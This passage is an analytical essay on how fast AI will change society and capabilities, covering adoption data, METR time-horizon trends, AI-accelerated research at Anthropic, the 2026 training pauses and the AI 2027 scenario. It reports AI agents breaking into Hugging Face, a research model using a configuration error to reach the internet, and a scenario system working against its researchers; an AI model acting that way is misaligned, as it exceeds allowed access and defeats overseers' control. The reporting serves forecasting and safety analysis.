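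Early adoption follows, as individuals try the product and learn where it fails. Adaptation comes last, when firms reorganise, as factories did for the electric motor, and legislatures and professions change their rules. It is usually the slowest stage because many people have to agree to the changes. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are widely recognised.

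| Stage | Narayanan's example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding; the need to learn from real use |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Unreliability; the last details of a real task |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning; safety |
| Adaptation | Software made for one person's needs | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

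The later stages also slow the earlier ones. In an invented example, a developer needs one year to build a new version of a medical system and two years to learn from its use in hospitals. If AI makes the building ten times faster, the cycle shortens only from 3 years to 2.1, because learning from hospital use still takes two years.

Some past forecasts support this account. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan says nobody has explained this growth by identifying a skill at which radiologists beat AI. In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of 2026 that proved very accurate about the technology, but its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded to one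 of the two writers. Narayanan and Kapoor chose both cases, so the cases show that such mistakes happen but not how often.

### Whether AI can shorten the delay

Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that institutions stay fixed. Narayanan compares the change he expects in people's work to the industrial revolution. In terms of the equation for an institution's adjustment, their claim is that the adjustment time τ is decades long and that better AI will do little to shorten it.

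Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. They apply this even to AI systems that build better AI systems, but concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such recursive self-improvement.

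A lot depends on whether τ stays constant. Suppose a country's medical licensing system has to move from an old form to a new one, and τ is 20 years (another invented figure). If τ stays constant, the system will have gone 39 percent of the way after ten years and 63 percent after twenty. If AI also helps the officials, lawyers and trainers who carry out the change, so that τ halves every five years, those figures rise to 66 percent and over 99 percent.

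In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan used software engineering as an example to argue that AI speeds up only part of the work. He divides most cognitive jobs into deciding, executing and delivering, and estimates that each takes about a third of the time. A software engineer decides what to build and how, writes the code, then checks it, fits it into the customer's systems and answers for it if it fails. If AI cut the time spent writing code to nothing, the same engineers could finish 50 percent more work. To make them ten times as productive, AI would also have to take over most of the deciding and delivering.

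Narayanan says that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps a little more slowly than before. Deciding and delivering now take up the time saved. Mounk asked why AI agents couldn't learn to decide and deliver too, over the next three, five or ten years. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI programs had already taken on much of the code review, which gives Mounk's question some force. But the company still needed people to answer for the product. That requirement comes from law and customers, which may change more slowly than a review procedure.

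*Lab vs. Life* raises the more general possibility that a sufficiently flexible AI system might fit into jobs as they stand, whereas earlier technologies made firms rearrange jobs around the machine. Firms would then adapt quickly because they would have less to change. This would suit a firm that wants its existing invoices processed faster, but it would help less where the gain depends on abandoning the old procedure, as it did with the factory's drive shafts.

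*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, disputes the comparison with earlier technologies. Its author accepts that institutions adapt slowly and thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are "closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But the author argues that slow adoption is due to the institutions, and is little evidence about the technology itself or about the world in fifty years. In the author's view, electricity gave people better tools for acting on their own ideas, whereas AI can replace the thinking. The author therefore disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about how far the change will go, and a forecaster interested only in the next ten years could accept most of both essays.

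The critic's best example does help in estimating how fast society will change. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, Kasparov promoted contests in which a human and a computer played as a team, and argued for years that such teams could beat the best computer alone. By about 2013, the human partner added nothing. If the same happened to human supervisors at work, firms that kept them would be paying people who didn't improve the results.

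Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess is unusual because it rewards sheer computation, while performance on most tasks is limited by missing knowledge or chance. A bad chess move also harms nobody outside the game. A hospital, by contrast, might keep a doctor in charge because patients can sue, even after the doctor no longer improves the diagnosis. Competition would put pressure on that arrangement, but only a change in liability law would end it.

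### New firms and rebuilt institutions

An industry can also change without its old firms reorganising. Mounk suggested that companies designed around AI from the start could replace human judgment more easily than existing ones. *Lab vs. Life* adds that change could also come from lightly regulated countries and from firms that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi licensing. Narayanan agreed that this was a key point of dispute, particularly with critics who share his timescale but expect a larger transformation.

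How quickly newcomers gain market share depends on their advantage over older firms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that firms built around AI start with 1 percent of a market. They will have half of it in under seven years if their sales double each year relative to the older firms' sales, and in about 25 years if their relative sales grow by 20 percent a year. The older firms' habits affect these times only by increasing the newcomers' advantage.

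New firms avoid the cost of reorganising, but their customers may still have to reorganise. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on tasks such as advice about spraying pesticide. Some industries also restrict entry. A new hospital, for instance, needs licensed doctors and insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect badly controlled AI to do badly in the market because it makes too many mistakes. This is plausible where customers notice the mistakes, but less plausible where the harm is delayed or falls on someone else.

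The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) expects newcomers to win, but he also expects the change to take a long time. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, he says he thinks people will have to rebuild all human institutions. He compares this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until it is hard to say whether it is the same ship. He had seen a think tank advertise for one person who, with AI agents, would do the work of a whole think tank. Lobbies, charities, film studios and DeepMind itself would need similar rebuilding.

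Cowen thinks "AI maniacs", people absorbed in the technology, are likely to displace the well-educated rule-followers who now run London's law, finance and consulting firms. One example is a 15-year-old with poor grades and a company building AI agents. He suggests that two-thirds of the rule-followers could lose their position over 20 to 25 years. Governments may try to prevent this, but he doubts they can keep out a more productive technology for long when people can do AI work from other countries.

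Cowen gives no date for the end of the rebuilding. He says the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well, and that AI should take less time than that but much more than the year or two that some people at AI companies expect. This range is a judgement, since his evidence is mostly anecdote and analogy. The evidence does show that people and firms can turn over rapidly during a transformation that lasts decades. Cowen also warns that rebuilding can go badly. He finds the pre-1940 buildings in Buffalo, New York, gorgeous and almost everything built there since the Second World War ugly, though the country was rich and good at construction.

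### A century of technology in ten years

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect technology to advance much faster than any of these writers do. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They base this on how fast human and AI research effort can grow. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. On the trends they describe, the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency improvements let each unit of computing power do about ten times as much as the year before, so the effective number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year.

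If the amount of research done by AI grew 25-fold a year, AI would do about 96 percent of all research one year after it matched the amount done by people. MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25-fold may be too low, because developers would also make each AI researcher more capable. Their argument depends on these trends continuing at least until AI matches human researchers, and they discuss limits such as power supply and chip production.

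To show what such a pace would mean, they compress 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought they would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

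Technology could speed up while people still think, talk and learn at their usual speed and many institutions keep fixed calendars. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through all of the twentieth century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They expect AI advisers to help, but not to remove the limit. They therefore treat the speed of institutions as roughly fixed, though they urge governments to improve those institutions beforehand.

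More research effort produces new technology faster in some fields than in others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, where experiments take time. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect slow progress in most work that depends on practical experience, much of which companies keep secret or never write down. They also distinguish an invention from its use. A laboratory could design a hundred new medicines in a year, but testing them, getting them approved and teaching doctors when to prescribe them could still take years.

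However, some technologies do not need institutions to adopt them. In a May 2026 follow-up to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse therefore depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

A forecaster should make the same distinction. Hospitals that are slow to change delay the benefits of a diagnostic system, but they don't delay a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen, and they may delay the response to an attack. When a technology can do harm without institutions adopting it, MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry about slow institutions applies even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy.

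### What the adoption figures count

Writers on both sides cite adoption figures that measure different things. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming reported in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If AI saves a quarter of those hours, labour productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which matches the range that Narayanan and Kapoor quote.

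The same survey found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20 percent of adults within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive and that the comparison ignores hours of use. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that social media, search and smartphones are better comparisons, and that a survey of adults misses AI running inside companies' own software. All these objections are reasonable. The data are from 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, so they are a poor guide to the share of working hours in which people use AI today.

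ChatGPT's user numbers provide little evidence of how people's work has changed. A popular chart shows it reaching 100 million users in about two months, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to curious early adopters. They add that it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. But in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. That figure counts a person who rewrote one email the same as a person who spent forty hours on legal research.

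Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between making a tool available and getting people to use it. They give the example of "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released these models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply after OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. The low figure supports their distinction, but a product change raised use without years of learning, so a developer can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption quickly.

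The main American series on AI use by firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks, so a bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could truthfully answer no. In late 2025, the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the reported share rose from roughly a tenth of firms to more than a sixth. Most of that jump reflects the new wording, so the answers to the two questions are better treated as separate series. The headline share also counts every firm equally, whether it has five staff or 5,000, and it counts a firm as a user whether it has bought one subscription or rebuilt its whole operation.

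Surveys of professions have a similar problem. The American Medical Association reported that a majority of doctors use AI, but that figure includes using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. To judge whether AI is changing medicine, a forecaster needs the smaller figure and evidence of what doctors do with the second opinion.

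Individuals can adopt AI quickly while their organisations change slowly, because one person can start using a chatbot in an afternoon but a new procedure needs agreement. Suppose a bank can change how it approves loans only if five departments agree in the same annual budget, and each has a 70 percent chance of agreeing (invented figures). The chance that all five agree is about 17 percent a year, even though most people in the bank favour the change and may already use AI at their desks.

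Many people feel that AI is spreading unusually fast. Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed this feeling as a cognitive bias, but later decided that it has a real cause. People adopted the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and connections improved, so they had time to learn. A new AI capability reaches everyone at once, and they have to decide immediately whether to use it. They usually decide not to, but still feel the pressure of the decision.

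A scholar of technology studies reached a similar view in November 2026 in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology. He told a meeting of historians that adoption had so far been ordinary and even boring, with enthusiasts showing what is possible and other people copying whatever proves useful. Where managers order staff to use AI, he counts the managers as the adopters. One such order can quickly raise use across a company, long before the staff find the tool useful. His remarks draw on decades of sociology but include no new measurements.

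### Young workers

Employment data come closer to measuring adaptation, and the studies conflict. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After controlling for firm-wide shocks, they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

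In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They found no significant effect on either, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

The studies differ in country, age group and outcome, so both could be right. If the young Americans in exposed jobs made up 2 percent of all workers (an invented share), a 13 percent fall in their number would lower total employment by about a quarter of a percent, which would be hard to see in national figures. In 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Kapoor and Narayanan cite his summary to support their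 account of the labour market.

The American result is also weaker evidence of rapid institutional change than it may appear, because a firm can stop hiring graduates without redesigning anything. It can leave posts empty and give the work to senior staff with AI tools. Entry-level hiring could therefore fall early even if adaptation takes decades. The fall could affect institutions later, because a firm that trains no juniors eventually has no experienced staff to check the AI's work.

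### What would count against each view

One objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is that any outcome fits it. They class even electricity as normal technology, so profound change would not refute the thesis, and they say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anybody doubt it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related complaint about the label. It describes AI systems involved in running Apple, suggests that they might be conscious and deserve legal rights, and rejects the idea that this would be normal technology.

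In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. They reply that they meant it as a weak claim about how technology affects society, and that it is worth stating because people who expect superintelligence hold a different view that seems just as obvious to them. This explains why they wrote the essay but leaves most of the objection unanswered, because a claim can contradict another view and still be hard to test.

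Narayanan and Kapoor said that 2027 would look much like 2025 and that transformation would take decades. They also made two narrower predictions that are easier to test. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that these two predictions are already false or soon will be. Even if that is right, it would show what AI can do but not how fast society will change, because hospitals could still take twenty years to reorganise even if an AI system beat every election forecaster.

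A fair test of how fast society changes has to start when AI can do the work in question. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into a warning system for detecting when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They accept that their claims about non-technical barriers would then face a much harder test. The observations below would count against one view or the other, though none would be decisive alone.

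| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Better AI will not greatly shorten adaptation (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Hospitals and banks complete each new reorganisation much faster than the last, without becoming less safe |
| New firms can bypass slow ones (Mounk; Second Thoughts) | Ten years after AI can do the work, firms built around it still have a small share of most markets |
| AI can bring a century of technology in a decade (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | AI does most research, but working prototypes of new drugs and machines appear no faster |
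| People will have to rebuild all institutions over a long period (Cowen) | Universities, firms and governments absorb AI with their main rules intact, or finish rebuilding within two years |

Most of these tests will take years, but we should learn sooner from software whether AI can shorten adaptation. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools had raised the amount of code far more than the number of releases. If AI can also speed up deciding and delivering, later studies using the same measures should find releases catching up with code. If releases still lag after several more generations of models, and teams have had time to change their procedures, Narayanan and Kapoor's account will look stronger in the industry where AI has spread fastest.

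## Forecasting what AI will be able to do

Software teams will get several more generations of models only if investors keep funding them, manufacturers keep supplying chips, laboratories keep training models and governments allow it. A forecaster who extrapolates from past AI progress assumes all of this, usually without saying so. Even a chart with only dates and test scores is a fixed-institution model, because the scores come from years in which those institutions behaved in a particular way.

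### A trend in hours of human work

The most widely cited line of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model should complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should complete half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish each one in ten minutes.

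METR times people on more than a hundred software tasks. It runs each model about eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 (an invented value), a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours succeeds on 80 percent of four-hour tasks. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the four-hour figure than the 16-hour one.

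METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it changed its set of tasks, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days (10-fold growth in a year) to 89 days (17-fold), although the models were the same. METR (2026) explains that the new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. Poleg, who charts METR's data, gives fitted doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, or roughly 4-fold and 7-fold growth in a year. A forecaster's choice of starting year and tasks can therefore change the predicted growth over a year more than fourfold.

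The latest values are unreliable, mainly because few tasks are long enough to measure them. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it added in May 2026, at 16 hours or more, and it calls anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. With β at 1 again, a model with a 16-hour horizon should pass half of the 16-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon should pass two-thirds. If the set contained six such tasks, the expected results would be three passes and four, a difference that luck could easily produce. Running the same six tasks more often would help only a little.

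Other measures still work at this level. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared straight lines with accelerating curves on four measures of capability, by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. Companies had to decide to spend computing power on training these models, and a line fitted to the years before that decision would have predicted too little progress.

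### Revenue, computing power and electricity

Revenue helps pay for computing power, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) adds up the revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers.

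Much of that acceleration could come from Anthropic's rising share of the combined revenue, even though it looks like a feedback loop gaining strength. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. If OpenAI starts with $60 of every $100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts with $40 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 6.1-fold in the first year and 7.8-fold in the second, although neither company has sped up. The combined growth rate can approach 10-fold but never exceed it. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing at anything like its old rate once it earns most of the revenue.

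Investors can fund spending that revenue does not cover. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its future training budgets depend partly on public shareholders, who may not be willing to wait long for returns.

Electricity is harder to buy quickly. Suppose a company wants three times as much computing power each year, and its chips do 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy as the year before (both figures are invented). Its demand for electricity grows 2.1-fold a year. If it starts with one gigawatt, it needs almost ten after three years, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Extending the computing trend for three years therefore assumes that utilities will build the necessary connections and that planning authorities will approve them.

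This matters less for a one-year forecast. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR looked for anything that would stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months and found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck. METR was not very confident in that conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

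### AI in the laboratories' own research

METR was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to unreleased models, computing data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own benchmark index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.

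METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, which implies that Anthropic would have sped up by only about 18 percent without it. Most of AI's help came from researchers using it as an assistant. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

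These are the best figures available, but outsiders can't check them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also lists METR's doubts about its own method. The index covers easily verified tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

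Figures for individual researchers are much higher and less useful. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, since people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that, if each line was as good as before, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. Demirer and colleagues found that the amount of code has grown much more than the number of software releases, which is a reason to doubt that the extra lines are worth as much as earlier ones.

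The speed-up is also hard to see from outside because companies hold some models back. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looks only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration becomes clear when METR adds the unreleased models. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they mean the trend in what companies have or the trend in what customers can use, since the two can differ.

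### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, the companies themselves began to interfere with the trend. In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the technology blog Tech Trenches. Fudan University summarises the usual argument for such a condition, which is that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer. Inc. Russia reports that in July, 1,178 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI if necessary, and that OpenAI and Anthropic backed them.

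OpenAI made the first of the year's training pauses described here. In August, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI said tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

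On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies across the industry must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but that "Progress will still seem fast". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed two days later. He said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress should be slower than it could be, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026).

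OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models again that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed both on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement. OpenAI later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost".

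Anthropic's delay became widely known on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay. The company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) also reports that, under a new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones, while Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days.

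In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers could relax as safety improved. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI promised to publish its own figures.

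In early December 2026, OpenAI is training its most capable models again, and Anthropic does not plan to begin pretraining its next one before January. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and Amodei expects that research to make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic is also keeping some newer models from general release until it can detect misuse better.

### One firm's schedule or the whole trend

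A pause can have two different effects on a trend. It can move the line to a later date and leave its slope alone, or it can make the line less steep. If a measure of AI doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in a year. If developers lose three months of that year, they have nine months left, and it grows 2^(9/4), or about 4.8-fold. The measure then stays three months late, but it still doubles every four months. (The doubling time and the lost months are invented for the example.)

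The actual interruptions were shorter, and none of them stopped all progress at the company involved. The table shows how much each interruption would lower the level of AI at a later date if it had done so and the doubling time were four months.

| Interruption | Length | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 14 days | 8% |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 6% |
| Anthropic, from November | At least 42 days | 21% |
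| The invented example | Three months | 41% |

Rivals reduce the effect further, because the frontier is the best model any company has. Suppose the leading company stops for three months while its nearest rival, one month behind, continues at the same pace. The frontier loses only the month the rival needs to catch up, and grows 6.7-fold over the year instead of 8-fold. It would lose the full three months only if all the companies near the front stopped together, which is why Anthropic attached a condition to its June pledge.

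The 14-day rule could affect the slope because it applies to every frontier model, but in its current form the effect is probably small. Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model every 60 days, and each one raises the speed of research by a tenth, from 2 to 2.2 times the speed without AI. Researchers can still use the previous model during the 14-day wait, so their average speed over the 60 days is 2.15 instead of 2.2, a loss of about 2 percent. A 60-day wait would always keep them one model behind and slow research by about 9 percent. Longer waits would matter more if each new model raised research speed by a larger amount.

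Tech Trenches raises the more basic objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see pretraining start. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month among the investor risks in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October. A false statement there carries legal penalties, so even this critic believes there was some delay. He also notes that the company kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

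The evidence so far supports the claim that two companies changed their schedules, but I have found no measurement that shows a slower trend. METR's assessment could not have detected a slowdown at Anthropic, because it ended in October, before the postponed training was due to start. If the delay matters, its effect should appear in models that Anthropic finishes in 2027.

### AI 2027 and research that speeds itself up

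Some forecasters include how institutions respond to AI in their forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which uses its best models in its own research. China's government concentrates its AI researchers in one project and steals an OpenBrain model. The American government fears losing the race and works more closely with the company. When researchers find signs that the newest system is working against them, a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down, and the scenario has an ending for each choice.

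AI 2027 is a co-evolution model in the form of a story, in which AI changes what governments fear and those fears lead them to help speed up AI. It assumes that competition will outweigh caution until late 2027, and that no one will seriously decide to slow down until alarming evidence emerges from inside a laboratory. The pauses of 2026 came earlier, though they were brief. Kokotajlo's previous forecast was far more accurate about technology than about society, so readers have some reason to trust the politics of this one less than its engineering.

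In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that the quantitative measures had advanced at very roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take about 37 months. In November, thezvi judged that METR's finding of a twofold speed-up put research several months ahead of the scenario. The two judgements don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and quantities, but neither shows whether the scenario as a whole is early or late.

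The group's later forecasts are conditional on progress being as fast as is technically feasible. An unconditional date would combine an estimate of how hard the remaining research is with an estimate of whether people will delay it. A reader who expects long pauses can accept the technical estimate and add her own delay. The drawback is that companies have already said they are going more slowly than they could. If they continue to do so, the condition will be false, and it won't count against the forecast if the capabilities arrive late.

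Much of the technical estimate depends on whether AI research can keep speeding itself up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues distinguish feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration, two ideas that people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow, which is true of most technologies. Self-sustaining acceleration is much rarer. It requires AI to be enough to speed up progress even when outside inputs, including the number of researchers and the computing power for training, don't grow.

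They derive the condition for this from elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another. A simplified version shows the idea. Let a 1 percent improvement in AI raise effective research effort by a percent, let 1 percent more effort raise the speed of progress by b percent, and let each 1 percent of progress make further progress d percent harder. If A is the level of AI, then

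growth rate of A ∝ A^(ab − d)

Progress accelerates by itself if ab is greater than d. With invented values of a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and d = 0.4, the growth rate falls by about 7 percent each time AI doubles, even though AI is helping with its own research. If a rises to 1, the growth rate increases by about 15 percent with each doubling. Institutions affect these numbers, since a company that restricts the use of its newest models lowers a.

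METR's result does not meet this definition. Training compute at Anthropic did not grow faster than before, but it was still growing, and nobody has shown what would happen to the pace of progress if that growth stopped. When thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, the extrapolation therefore includes continued spending on computers.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested what AI agents can do without researchers directing them. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer each one. They then asked the researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress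 on the questions.

Two papers are a small sample, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested in the first half of the year were older than the internal models METR saw in the autumn. Still, the results are compatible, because AI can double the pace of a laboratory in which people choose the questions and judge the answers, yet achieve little when it has to do both. In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over that judgement within about two years. A forecaster who expects the same should watch for agents passing tests like the one Kirgis and colleagues ran, because an increase in merged code would not show that AI had taken over the judgement.

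### Writing the conditions down

A usable forecast specifies its measure, including the version of the test, and whether unreleased models count. It also states the institutional conditions it depends on, in terms that somebody could check, and the probability that they will hold. The condition "if current trends continue" is too vague, because nobody could say afterwards whether they did.

Here is an invented example. By the end of 2027, at least one company will have a model, released or not, with a 50 percent time horizon of 100 hours, on a set of tasks that METR considers reliable at that length. The conditions are that none of the three leading companies stops frontier training for more than 90 days in total, that no government bans training runs of the present size, and that the three companies' combined computing power at least doubles. The forecaster gives the prediction a 60 percent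 chance if all the conditions hold and 25 percent if any of them fails, and she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that they will hold. Her overall figure is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 25% = 49.5%

Because she gives an overall figure, she can't excuse a bad forecast by saying that a condition failed. The separate figures let her revise only the part that needs it. If Anthropic extended its delay in January and she cut the chance that the conditions hold to 40 percent, her overall figure would fall to 39 percent, and a reader could see that she had changed her mind about the companies, not the technology.

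## Judging whether AI is aligned

An analyst who treats institutions as fixed can ask about model-level alignment, meaning whether a single AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. She doesn't have to ask whether those people mean well, because she assumes that courts, competitors and elections will keep restraining them. If institutions can change, she also has to ask whether those restraints will survive. That is a question about system-level alignment, meaning whether the whole arrangement of AI systems, firms, markets and states serves the people in it.

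In a hypothetical example, an insurer could save $1,000 by underpaying a claim. One customer in ten would sue, and each lawsuit costs $15,000, so underpaying would cost $1,500 on average and the insurer pays in full. It then buys an AI system that estimates how likely each customer is to sue, and instructs the system to minimize total costs. Underpaying a customer with a 4 percent chance of suing costs only $600 on average, so the system underpays her. The system does exactly what the insurer asked, but the law no longer protects her, even though it hasn't changed.

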